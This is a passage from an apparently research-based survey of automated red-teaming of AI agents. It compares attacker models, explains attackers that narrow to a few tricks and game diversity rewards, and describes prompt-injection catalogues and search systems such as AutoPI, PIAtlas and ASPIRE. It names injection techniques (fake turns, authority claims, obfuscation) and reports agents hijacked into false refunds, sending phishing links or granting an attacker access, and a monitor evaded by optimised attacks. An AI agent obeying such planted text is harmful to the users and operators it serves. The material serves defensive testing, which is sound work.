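The same defence can look strong or weak depending on how the tester generates attacks. Humanbound (2026), a company that offers hosted attack models, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of a GPT-5.4-based monitor that watches another agent for misbehaviour. In the same scenario, the monitor missed at most 0.5% of attacks from a model that had only been told to attack, but 20.8% of attacks optimised with reinforcement learning.

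*DeepSeek vs OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) describes Humanbound's comparison of two attacking models, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The target was a customer-support bot running on GPT-4o-mini. It could look up orders and issue refunds, and it had records of only two real orders. Its instructions were to solve problems "in as few steps as possible", which is reasonable for a support bot but makes it easier to trick. Each attacker completed two rounds of 97 conversations with the bot, and each conversation lasted up to eight turns.

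An attack succeeded if the bot issued a refund for an order that did not exist. Humanbound checked this in the log of the bot's actions rather than using a judge model. DeepSeek got false refunds in 41 conversations in its first run and 50 in its second, while Luna got them in 7 and 10.

Part of the gap exists because Luna did not always act as an attacker. DeepSeek played a persistent, believable customer, but Luna sometimes told the bot not to issue a refund without checking. In Luna's first run, the final paragraph of 57 of its 776 messages began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I won't". DeepSeek wrote one such message in its first run and none in its second. The experiment's author also suspected that Luna sometimes slipped into the bot's role, but did not test this.

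*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) examines more than 500 attacker-target pairs and finds that success drops sharply when the target is more capable than the attacker. But general ability alone does not reliably predict how well a model will attack, because an able model that holds back can do worse than a weaker one that fully attempts the task. A low success rate from a single attacker might therefore mean that the target is robust, that the attacker is too weak, or that the attacker held back.

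Humanbound has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of attacker matters, just as Lasso has one in drawing attention to agentic red teaming. The refund counts are still fairly convincing, because the criterion was simple and the gap was large. But they come from tests on one small bot, and Luna might have come out ahead against a different target.

### Separating runs from attackers

Humanbound's numbers are a simple example of how a tester can separate variation between runs from variation between attackers. Luna averaged 8.5 false refunds per run, and DeepSeek averaged 45.5.

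The variance between runs is a standard measure of how widely an attacker's results spread. For each attacker, it is the sum of the squared differences between each run's result and that attacker's average, divided by the number of runs minus one.

- Luna: (1.5² + 1.5²) / 1 = 4.5
- DeepSeek: (4.5² + 4.5²) / 1 = 40.5
- average of the two: 22.5

The square root of 22.5 is about 4.7, so a typical run lands around five refunds from its attacker's average.

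**Between attackers.** The two averages lie 18.5 on either side of their midpoint, 27, so their variance is 18.5² + 18.5² = 684.5. Some of that is luck, because each average comes from only two runs. To remove it, divide the variance between runs by the number of runs per attacker and subtract:

variance between attackers = 684.5 − 22.5 / 2 = 673.25

The total variance is then 673.25 + 22.5 = 695.75, and about 97% of it comes from differences between the attackers. Humanbound would have learned much less from running Luna again than it did from trying a second model.

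The same calculation gives the opposite answer for Go-Explore. The two rules average 1.8 and 4.6 findings, and the variance between these averages is 3.92. The variance between seeds is 22.25, which divided by the five seeds gives a larger figure, 4.45. Chance variation between seeds is therefore enough to explain the whole difference between the two rules.

Go-Explore's runs probably vary more, relative to their averages, because each is one continuous search that keeps returning to situations it has saved. One lucky step early on can lead to a dozen similar findings, while a run that misses that step may find nothing. Each of Humanbound's runs contains 97 separate conversations, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. Results within a session also depend on one another when an agent carries lessons from one attack to the next, so a tester should count the whole session as one run, however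 many attacks it contains.

The 97% is a rough figure because it comes from two attackers with two runs each. DeepSeek's two runs also used different hosting companies, one of which ran a compressed version of the model, and the attacker sent 776 messages in the second run, compared with 580 in the first. Either difference could have contributed to the rise from 41 to 50, but chance alone could easily produce a rise of that size.

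### When an upgraded attacker makes the target look worse

Suppose a shop tests this support bot in spring with Luna as the attacker and finds that 7% of conversations end in a false refund. In autumn the shop uses DeepSeek as the attacker instead and finds 42%. The bot appears to have become six times easier to trick, although nobody has changed it.

Changing the attacker can also hide a real decline in the bot's security. Suppose instead that the shop starts with DeepSeek, whose average over both runs was 47%, and then updates the bot in a way that doubles Luna's success rate. If the shop also switches to Luna, the reported rate falls from 47% to about 18%. The bot would appear more secure, though using Luna both times would have shown that it had become less so.

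The shop can address this problem by running both the old and new attackers on the current bot when it adopts a new one. The difference between their results comes from the attackers, and the old attacker's results can still be compared with earlier ones. The shop should keep the harness the same during these tests and make any changes to it separately.

This becomes harder when the attacker is a hosted model, because its provider may update or withdraw it. The shop could keep an unchanged reference target, such as an open-weight model on its own computers, and run every new attacker against it. If success against the reference target jumps, the attacker has probably become stronger. The jump won't be exactly the same size against the bot, because an attacker can improve against one target and not another. OpenAI faces the same problem with GPT-Red, because success rates from successive versions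 of an attacker won't form a single trend.

### What another tester needs to know

Michael Sromin, an engineer at Lasso, told TechTalks that a report should name the model and harness together, change one thing at a time, and measure losses from translation between formats separately. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each pair of model and target, which is enough to detect only large differences. For someone else to repeat a test, the report also has to state:

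- **The models:** the exact version of the attacker, target and any judge, with the hosting company, the dates and settings such as temperature. An omitted setting was enough to make Claude's paths incomparable in Erdem's study.
- **The harness:** its version, the full text it sends to the attacking model, how much of the conversation it keeps, and when it steps in. Erdem's harness told models to move on if they got stuck, which helped them finish.
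- **The task:** the goals, the attacker's tools and its knowledge of the target, and the target's state at the start of each run. In Erdem's study, one attack tool kept its saved results from earlier runs. Erdem estimates that this saved a few seconds per run and did not change the number of rounds.
- **The attempt budget:** the limits on queries, turns and time, and what ends a run.
- **The outcomes:** what counts as a success, who or what checks it, and the result of every run with its seed, including the runs that failed. Errors, blocked requests and refusals by the attacker need their own counts.

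Even with all this, another tester won't get the same conversations. A seed fixes the choices of a program like Go-Explore, but the target still samples its replies, and Anthropic warns that its models are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. A repeat succeeds if it produces a similar range of results over many runs.

Published logs let readers check results when the runs can't be repeated because a provider has changed or withdrawn a model. Erdem released the logs of all 400 runs along with the software. Anyone who doubts the corrected account of Claude's refusals can search the logs for the overload messages without running Claude Sonnet 4 again.

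## Attackers that narrow to a few techniques

Repeating a test shows how much an attacker's results vary by chance, but it can't reveal a blind spot that every run shares. Reinforcement learning tends to create such blind spots. Once an attacker has found a trick that works, further training mostly produces more of the same trick, so its success rate rises while the range of faults it can find shrinks. The 2022 question-writing model that kept generating questions about invisibility was an early example. Two research projects in November 2026 measured how much variety attackers lose this way and how much the loss harms a developer who trains a model on their attacks.

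### Why a reward for success leads to repetition

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied how an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B learned to jailbreak Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful goal. A classifier scored each attack 1 if the target's reply was harmful and 0 if not, and this score was the only reward. The attacker's instructions described no techniques, so it had to find its own.

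The training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attack with the other 15 on the same goal:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the attack's score, r̄ is the average score of the 16 attacks and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. The attacker becomes more likely to write that attack again if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

If two of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets an A of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The successes get the same A whether they use one trick or two different ones, because the formula doesn't account for how an attack works.

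Once training has spread one of those tricks, 14 of the 16 attacks might use it and succeed, while the other two try something new and fail. The 14 repetitions get about +0.4 each, and the two new attacks get about −2.6 each. As the trick becomes more reliable, training pushes more strongly against new attacks that fail, while a new attack that succeeds earns no more than another repetition. If all 16 attacks succeed, every A is zero, and nothing pushes the attacker back towards variety. Tava's set-up included a small penalty for drifting away from the untrained model, but it restrains the attacker only weakly and doesn't reward new ideas.

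### How much variety the attacker lost

Tava's measure is called attack diversity retention. At each check, the attacker writes eight attacks on each test goal, and the software measures the distance in meaning between each pair of attacks on the same goal. Retention is the average distance for the trained attacker divided by the average for the attacker before training, so a value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were at the start. In the second of Tava's three runs, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, a retention of 0.60.

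Each run updated the attacker 24 times. After every second update, the target also trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava decided in advance that retention and its whole 95% interval had to fall below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. The table shows retention at the three planned checks and the share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded. Tava measured success against the original Phi-4-mini, so the target's training doesn't affect these figures.

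| Attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 4% success | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 0% |
| 8 | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
| 16 | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| 24 | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at the last check. The success rate rose from check to check except at the end of the first run, when it fell from 92% to 85%, a difference of two goals.

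Variety rose before it fell. Retention reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two in the second. This early rise may be largely noise, because the runs differed most in the first two updates. Few attacks were succeeding at that stage, so there was little for the reward to reinforce. A tester who checked variety only near the start of training would have found no problem.

The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a thought experiment also rose, from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The share that asked for the content in another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. By the end, fiction and thought experiments accounted for 79% of successes in the first run, while successes in the third run were divided among four techniques, none above 32%. Both runs had a retention of 0.63, so the measure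 shows how similar the attacks are but not how many techniques the attacker still uses.

Three features of the experiment make the size of the fall in retention uncertain. Tava ended training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that retention was clearly below 0.75 in every run. Retention fluctuates (in the first run it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping after a low reading can exaggerate the fall. The test panel had only 26 goals, one of which dropped out because the untrained attacker had not produced enough usable attacks on it. The attacks also grew longer, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer attacks are more similar to each other on this measure even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals around those figures extend above 0.75 but stay below 1, so some loss of variety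 is well supported, but a loss of more than a quarter is less certain.

### Where the narrowing starts

The target may cause the narrowing, because fewer kinds of attack work as it learns to refuse more of them. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested this by training one attacker against a target that learned and another against a target that never changed. After 12 updates, the first attacker retained 0.89 of its variety and the second retained 0.50. After 24 updates, the figures were 0.55 and 0.52, so training the target delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. A third attacker, which learned at half the speed, still had all its variety after 12 updates and 0.71 of it after 24, but by then it was the least successful of the three.

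Tava ran each version only once. The first two attackers had identical settings until the target's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The gap of 0.39 after 12 updates is probably too large to be chance variation, but its exact size is unreliable.

Successful attacks were also less varied than the rest from the beginning. In all 72 attacker updates from the three original runs, they lay closer together than the full set of attacks on the same goals. In the follow-up, an attack that resembled a recent success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that did not. Some patterns work better than others against a given target and judge, and rewarding only success then makes those patterns more common. Once one pattern had taken over, attacks that used it had an average A near zero, while the remaining alternatives had a negative average,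 much as in the example with 14 repetitions.

Tava doesn't establish whether the favoured patterns exploit a weakness in the target or a bias in the judge, because no person or second judge checked the verdicts. If the judge classifier too often counts harmful-sounding stories as successes, the attacker has narrowed to patterns that exploit that error.

*Active Attacks* (2025) reports better results than Tava from changing the target. It periodically gives the target more safety training, so attacks that used to earn a reward stop working and the attacker has to look for different ones. It reports a relative gain of more than 400-fold over earlier attackers on one of its success measures. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, those attackers must have scored below 0.25%, which makes the ratio less impressive than it sounds. The results may differ from Tava's because of how much the target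 learned. Each of Tava's target updates took only about 12 small steps, and successful attacks kept working afterwards at nearly the same rate. Training against many targets at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, is another way to push an attacker to find different attacks.

### A larger haul and a weaker defence

Narrowing matters most when a developer uses the attacks as training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attacker that breaks more tasks also supplies better training data. It compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published methods for training an attacker to write indirect prompt injections. Both use group-relative rewards like Tava's.

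Each attacker practised on the same 560 tasks, in which an agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B used tools such as email and banking. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working injections, while PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and produced 7,132. The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each attacker's injections, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

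The researchers tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that were absent from both models' training. One was a fixed list of injections. The other two were TAP and the evolutionary search that had beaten most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Both revised each injection based on what the agent did, with up to about 250 attempts per task. For each model, the researchers reported the result of the most successful attack. They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, and with a simpler kind of retraining in which the model learns to imitate its own behaviour when no injection is present.

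| Model and retraining | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The more successful attacker produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that the bigger collection added copies of similar attacks without covering more kinds of attack.

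The test is small, however, and apart from the gap of eight tasks in the first row, no pair of results differs by more than two tasks. If the two models in that row were equally robust and each task were independent, chance would produce a gap of eight or more about one time in twelve. Each combination also has only one result, and a second training run might have found different tricks. On Llama, the two attackers had broken similar shares of the tasks (27% and 25%), so those rows are a weak test of whether breaking more tasks helps.

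The 40 tasks aren't typical either. Trying both searches on all 420 available tasks would have taken up to about 209,000 runs for each model, so He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple injections had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rate of 19 in 40 is therefore not an estimate of how often the retrained agent would fail in use.

PISmith supplied 2,850 more working injections than RL-Hammer and broke twice as many tasks, but training on its injections brought no clear gain in robustness. A developer therefore can't assume that training on more successful attacks will make a model safer. The claim that narrowness made the model worse remains a hypothesis, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown it to be the only cause.

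### Variety in wording only

Both attackers already had measures against repetition. PISmith gives its attacker a bonus for choosing less predictable words. According to *PISmith* (2026), the weight of this bonus ranges from 0.01 down to 0.001 and is controlled by a reward threshold of 0.5. When the attacks in a group do well enough, the bonus shrinks to its lowest value, so the attacker has less incentive to explore once it finds something that works.

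*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attacker that tended to settle on one universal pattern when it wasn't rewarded for variety. In some cases it wrapped the same opening and closing sentences around any goal, so a person could have copied the template and done without the attacker. The paper also describes several rewards for variety and how the attacker got around them.

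The designers first rewarded the attacker for writing injections that shared few words. Measured overlap fell from 0.56 to 0.02 and the attacker still succeeded every time, but it had mostly changed capital letters and swapped words. They then rewarded distance in meaning, which Tava also measures. The attacker responded by putting a different irrelevant question in front of the same injection each time. Similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.36, and the attacks succeeded 99% of the time. A language model used to rate the injections' similarity also counted the filler as real variety, and its rating fell from 0.96 to 0.01. People had to read the injections to see that the underlying trick had not changed.

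As with a weak judge, the attacker learns to satisfy the measurement, and changing the wording takes less than finding a new weakness.

Measures based on wording can miss narrowing even when the attacker has no reason to game them. In Tava's follow-up, more than 80% of the attacks in the main run eventually began with the same four words. But a measure of shared three-word phrases stayed within about 4% of its starting value, because two attacks on the same goal rarely share many phrases anyway. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains attackers for jailbreaks over several turns, finds that an attack's goal distorts measures of distance in meaning. Two attacks that use the same trick for different goals can look far apart, which is why Beutel and colleagues removed the topic from their measure and Tava compared only attacks on the same goal.

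Two general remedies for GRPO's tendency to narrow had the same problem. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported the loss of variety that Tava later reproduced, and they tried both remedies. PISmith's word-level bonus helped slightly but was hard to tune. A newer method kept the attacker's word choice unpredictable, but the dominant strategy did not change. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a reward for variety probably has to apply to strategies instead of words.

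### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE takes that approach. Whenever an injection works, a small language model writes a short explanation of how the injection diverted the agent, leaving out the specific task. One explanation might be that the text presented the user's request as already complete, and another that it disguised an order as an item on the agent's to-do list. The software turns the explanations into lists of numbers and looks for 32 basic techniques that, in combination, account for all of them. It rebuilds this dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't earn a new reward by returning to a technique it has dropped.

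A second model then grades how fully the known techniques explain each new injection, on a scale that runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The extra reward is

variety reward = success × (1 − explained)

An injection that fails earns nothing, which stops the attacker from writing nonsense that fits no technique. A successful injection that uses a familiar technique earns almost no variety reward, however unusual its wording. The attacker still gets the ordinary reward for success, which has twice the weight of the variety reward.

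The attacker remained successful while varying its techniques. It broke 70.5% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith, and 41% on Llama, where neither rival exceeded 28%. Models retrained on its injections also did best in all four set-ups. After reinforcement learning, the strongest unseen attack hijacked 8 of the 40 tasks on Qwen3-4B and 4 on Llama. After imitation, it hijacked 1 and 2, respectively. The attacker's collection of injections was both the largest and the most varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, but PISmith's result suggests that size alone would not have been enough.

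The model that grades novelty may be a weak point, because He and colleagues have not compared its grades with human ones, and an attacker could learn to fool it as RL-Hammer's attacker fooled simpler measures. The hijacking results don't depend on those grades, because AgentDojo's own program checks whether the agent carried out the planted task.

Imitation with RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to about 16%, and an agent that does little is hard to hijack. PIPETTE therefore retrains the agent differently, teaching it to check before each action whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. The training also rewards each word of the agent's output that would be more probable if the agent had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it. After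 this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%, and Llama completed 41%.

On AgentDojo, fixed injections succeeded against the two small retrained models less than 0.5% of the time on average. The adaptive searches did better, and the table shows how many of the 40 difficult tasks they broke.

| Model | Unprotected: TAP | Unprotected: evolutionary search | With PIPETTE: TAP | With PIPETTE: evolutionary search |
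|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 37 | 2 | 4 |

These are large improvements, but the searches were fairly weak. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, and the searches had less than a third of the query budget used in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacking model also received no instructions specific to PIPETTE, although the researchers assume an adversary who knows the defence. PIPETTE trains its attacker only against the unprotected model, so that attacker can't find weaknesses that the retraining introduces. On Qwen3.6-27B, the protected agent also finished fewer of the users' tasks while under attack, 35 or 36 out of 40 instead of 39.

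### When narrowing does little harm, and how to avoid it

A narrow attacker is enough to show that a system can be broken, since that takes only one reliable trick. RL-Hammer's universal templates are alarming because they are so easy to reuse. Narrowing becomes a problem when a tester wants to know which weaknesses remain.

Training against narrow attacks can also improve a model's defences, up to a point. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B target alongside an attacker that had narrowed to a few framings. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which look quite different from the attacker's, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Another joint training method reduced the same model's rate on these jailbreaks to 10.3%, so better protection was possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues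 suspect that the narrow range of attacks explains the gap, but they did not test this with a more varied attacker.

Several other results suggest that developers can avoid much of the narrowing. *CoFiBreak* rewards its attacker first for using different strategies and then for varying the content within a strategy. The attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 98.8% of the goals in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Tava also used. Against leading models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best earlier method. A training run costs about $24 in fees for the models that judge strategy and variety. However, the list of strategies is fixed, so the attacker gets no reward for inventing a new one.

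Simply asking for variety does not seem to work. In tests of indirect injections, Beutel and colleagues had each attacker write ten attacks in a row, with instructions to make them different. Attackers without special training did not produce more varied attacks as the series went on. The attacker that was rewarded in training for differing from its earlier attacks did, and ended up nearly as varied as an untrained model.

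Adding a variety reward can also make training less stable. In one set-up in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the reward slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of goal but raised it on unfamiliar ones, and the successful attacks became more varied. In another set-up, which had worked best without the reward, adding it made training collapse for reasons the researchers could not explain, and the attacker almost stopped succeeding.

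A cruder solution is to train several attackers and pool their results. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* notes that RL-Hammer settles on different strategies when it starts from different random seeds, so five narrow attackers may cover more than one attacker with five times the budget. Similarly, Bhatt and colleagues found with Go-Explore that groups of attackers discovered more types of attack than single attackers, which found more variations on one type. Pooling doesn't need a measure of variety that an attacker could learn to game, but each extra attacker needs its own training run and many queries to the target.

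## Counting techniques as well as successes: AutoPI and ASPIRE

A tester who pools several attackers still needs to know how many different weaknesses they have found. An attack success rate can't show this, because an attacker can break hundreds of scenarios with one trick. Two systems from 2026, AutoPI and ASPIRE, also count the kinds of attack that worked.

### How a missing technique distorts a test

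An adversary needs only one technique that works, so a target is only as strong as its weakest point. *AutoPI* expresses this as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a target survives the best possible attacker who may use only techniques of class c. If C is the set of all classes and a test includes only some of them, the set S, then

min R_c over the classes in S ≥ min R_c over the classes in C

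The left side is the weakest point the test can find, and the right side is the weakest point that exists. Suppose a target survives 90% of scenarios against one class of attack, 80% against a second and 30% against a third. A tester who tries only the first two will report 80%. Adding a class to the test can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so omitting one can make the target look stronger than it is, but never weaker.

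The inequality assumes ideal attackers and a judge that makes no mistakes. A judge that records false successes can still make a target look weaker than it is. Even the right side can overstate the target's robustness, because an adversary may switch classes between scenarios. If one class breaks half the scenarios and another class breaks the other half, the target survives 50% of scenarios against each class alone but none against an attacker who uses both.

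The main example in *AutoPI* comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of a set of tool-use scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. It resisted in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker had to use turn injection, in which planted text imitates the formatting of a new turn in the conversation. A general attacker can use turn injection too, so a perfect search would have broken at least as many scenarios without the restriction. The general attacker presumably tried turn injection too few times to make it work.

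Google rewards its red-teaming system for finding new manipulation techniques, not new wordings. A search rewarded for new wordings can still settle on one trick, as RL-Hammer's attacker did. Google also uses successful attacks as training data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes an earlier Google DeepMind framework that continuously runs a suite of adaptive attacks against Gemini. Google trains Gemini on a broad variety of attacks because training on hand-written attacks may not teach a model to resist unfamiliar ones.

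Anthropic found such a gap in Claude Opus 5.5. According to *AutoPI*, training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted. A test limited to tool results would have missed this problem and shown only an improvement.

Google has not published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders cannot check what its system counts as new. Comparing attackers from different laboratories requires a public list of techniques.

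### PIAtlas, a catalogue of injections

AutoPI uses a catalogue called PIAtlas, which its two designers published separately. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK* that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive about 10^250 different 50-token texts, too many for any attacker to try. They conjecture that successful injections are clustered, with one cluster for each way of constructing the text, and that small edits to an injection rarely move it from one cluster to another.

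They derived the classes from a simplified account of what a model does before it acts on an instruction. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against others, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the request in context, and chooses a form of response. Each class of injection interferes with one of these steps by changing one part of the text but not the attacker's request.

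| Part of the text that changes | Examples | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Plain commands, orders to override earlier ones | 7 | 26 |
| Apparent source (structural spoofing) | Fake turns, fake status messages | 5 | 14 |
| Legibility (obfuscation) | Encodings, a switch of language | 8 | 29 |
| Reason to comply (social engineering) | Claims of authority, urgency | 7 | 32 |
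| Situation (scenario framing) | Personas, fiction, games | 4 | 13 |
| Form of the response (output coercion) | Forced formats, suppressed refusals | 3 | 18 |

The total is 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. This account fits some research on language models' internals, which shows, for example, that models can represent planted text in the user's style as the user's own words, even when tags mark it as a tool's output.

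PIAtlas by design leaves out how the text arrives, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. The same false claim of authority counts as one technique whether it arrives in an email or on a web page, so an attacker can't raise its coverage by reusing an old technique in a new place. But a tester who gets every technique to work in emails still doesn't know which ones work on web pages.

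To compare the classes with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them. The usual benchmarks for agents' defences contained only two to four of the six classes. Structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering were far more common in LLMail-Inject, a contest against a live defence, than in the curated datasets. A defence could therefore do well on a standard benchmark without being tested against the kinds of attack that people use on a live defence.

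### A sweep through the catalogue

AutoPI takes each scenario from an existing benchmark, which fixes the user's task and the attacker's goal. Its attacking model receives both, plus the definition of one sub-technique and usually an example, and writes a short line of text to plant. The software puts the line where the target will read it and runs the target. The benchmark's checker, usually a program, then determines whether the target carried out the attacker's goal.

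The attacking model works through all 132 sub-techniques in this way and then returns to the lines that failed. A judge model reads the record of each failure and gives a reason for it, for example that the target treated the line as data and ignored it, or flagged it as out of place. The judge is not allowed to suggest a fix. The attacking model uses the diagnosis to write three new versions of the line, all with the same sub-technique. AutoPI opens with one stock injection, so its full budget is 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario, though it stops at the first success.

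In one scenario, the user asked an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, while the attacker wanted the agent to send a phishing link. A line disguised as an error message worked on the seventh attempt. A program checks the outcome on this benchmark, so a wrong diagnosis by the judge can waste attempts but can't create a false success.

### More broken scenarios or more techniques

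The designers compared this sweep with a search that ignores the catalogue and keeps rewriting the stock injection. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in about 950 scenarios from AgentDojo. The stock injection was a good starting point, because AgentDojo's authors had written it for these scenarios. *AutoPI* gives the results for both searches after at most 529 attempts per scenario:

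| Search | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the stock injection | 67.0% | 20 |
| Sweep, then revision of failures | 42.9% | 31 |

Rewriting found all 20 of its techniques within the first 100 attempts, and 99% of its successes kept at least one technique from the stock injection. Its later attempts broke more scenarios but revealed no new kind of weakness. The sweep had found 24 techniques after 100 attempts and kept finding new ones.

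The higher success rate depended on starting from a good known attack. On the 41 scenarios from the 2025 Gray Swan contest, the same stock injection broke none. Rewriting it broke 12, and the sweep broke 14. That difference is too small to show which search is better on these scenarios, but rewriting no longer had its large advantage.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning in the *Climbing the Hill* project succeeded more often than both searches. With the same amount of computing, including an estimate for its training, it broke 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios. More than 99% of its successful attacks contained a claim of authority, and between them they used 21 techniques.

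### ASPIRE's search for new scenarios

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with an attacker that invents its own scenarios. The system, built mainly at Google, first examines the target's tools and the places where outside text can reach it. It then proposes tests, each combining a harmful consequence, a method of manipulation and an environment, such as an inbox or a calendar. Another component writes the text to plant and an innocent user request that should lead the target to read it.

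After each test, ASPIRE records how far the planted text got. The target may never have retrieved it, may have read and ignored it, or may have planned the harmful action without completing it. ASPIRE keeps these results in a map of possible routes from outside text to harmful actions, which marks each step as supported, blocked or untested, among other labels. Two experts, both language models with their own instructions, use the map to choose the next tests. The Explore expert looks for consequences that the tests have not yet produced, and the Exploit expert revises attacks that nearly worked and tries to extend earlier successes.

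ASPIRE counts each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment as one unique vulnerability once a test of it succeeds. He and colleagues ran the system with each expert alone and with both:

| Experts | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A tester who looked only at the success rate would prefer Exploit to Explore and miss most of the vulnerabilities. The gap is partly due to the design, though, because the Exploit expert alone could use only the candidates from the initial examination. The two experts together did best on both measures, so more variety did not have to mean a lower success rate. But they may also have had more tries, since each expert normally proposes up to eight tests per round.

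The success rates in this table are shares of tests, while AutoPI's are shares of scenarios, so they can't be compared. ASPIRE can also choose consequences that are easy to cause and write user requests that make the attack easier. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to review a schedule and handle any follow-ups, and the planted text is an action item in the calendar. An agent that carries it out is arguably doing what the user asked. Three rival attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests against the same target model, but their user tasks were fixed.

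Even so, some of ASPIRE's findings are serious. In a simulated GitHub workflow, it got an agent to register an attacker's access key, which would have given the attacker lasting access to private code.

ASPIRE's counts also change the ranking of defences. He and colleagues used the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks to test ASPIRE against three defences that *The Attacker Moves Second* had also attacked.

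| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities | Methods that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 | 6 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 | 6 |

PIGuard reduced the success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed the most unique vulnerabilities. The difference of six vulnerabilities between them could be due to chance, given how much such searches vary from run to run. None of the defences completely stopped any of the six methods, though a single success anywhere was enough for a method to count as still working.

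### How evenly the successes are spread

A count of methods is the same whether an attacker uses them all equally or uses one almost every time. He and colleagues therefore add two measures that ecologists use to describe the mix of species in a habitat. If n_k of an attacker's N vulnerabilities fall into category k, then p_k = n_k / N is that category's share. With K categories, the measures are

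normalised entropy: H = −(Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln K

Gini-Simpson index: D = 1 − Σ p_k²

Normalised entropy is 0 when all the vulnerabilities fall into one category and 1 when every category has an equal share. The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two vulnerabilities drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. Entropy is more sensitive to rare categories than the Gini-Simpson index, which depends mostly on the common ones.

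Suppose an attacker finds 20 vulnerabilities using four methods, 17 with the first method and one with each of the others. The shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so

H = −(0.85 ln 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 ln 0.05) / ln 4 = (0.138 + 0.449) / 1.386 = 0.42

D = 1 − (0.85² + 3 × 0.05²) = 1 − 0.73 = 0.27

Here is the same calculation for two more invented attackers, each also with 20 vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerabilities per method | Methods that worked | Normalised entropy | Gini-Simpson |
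|---|---|---|---|
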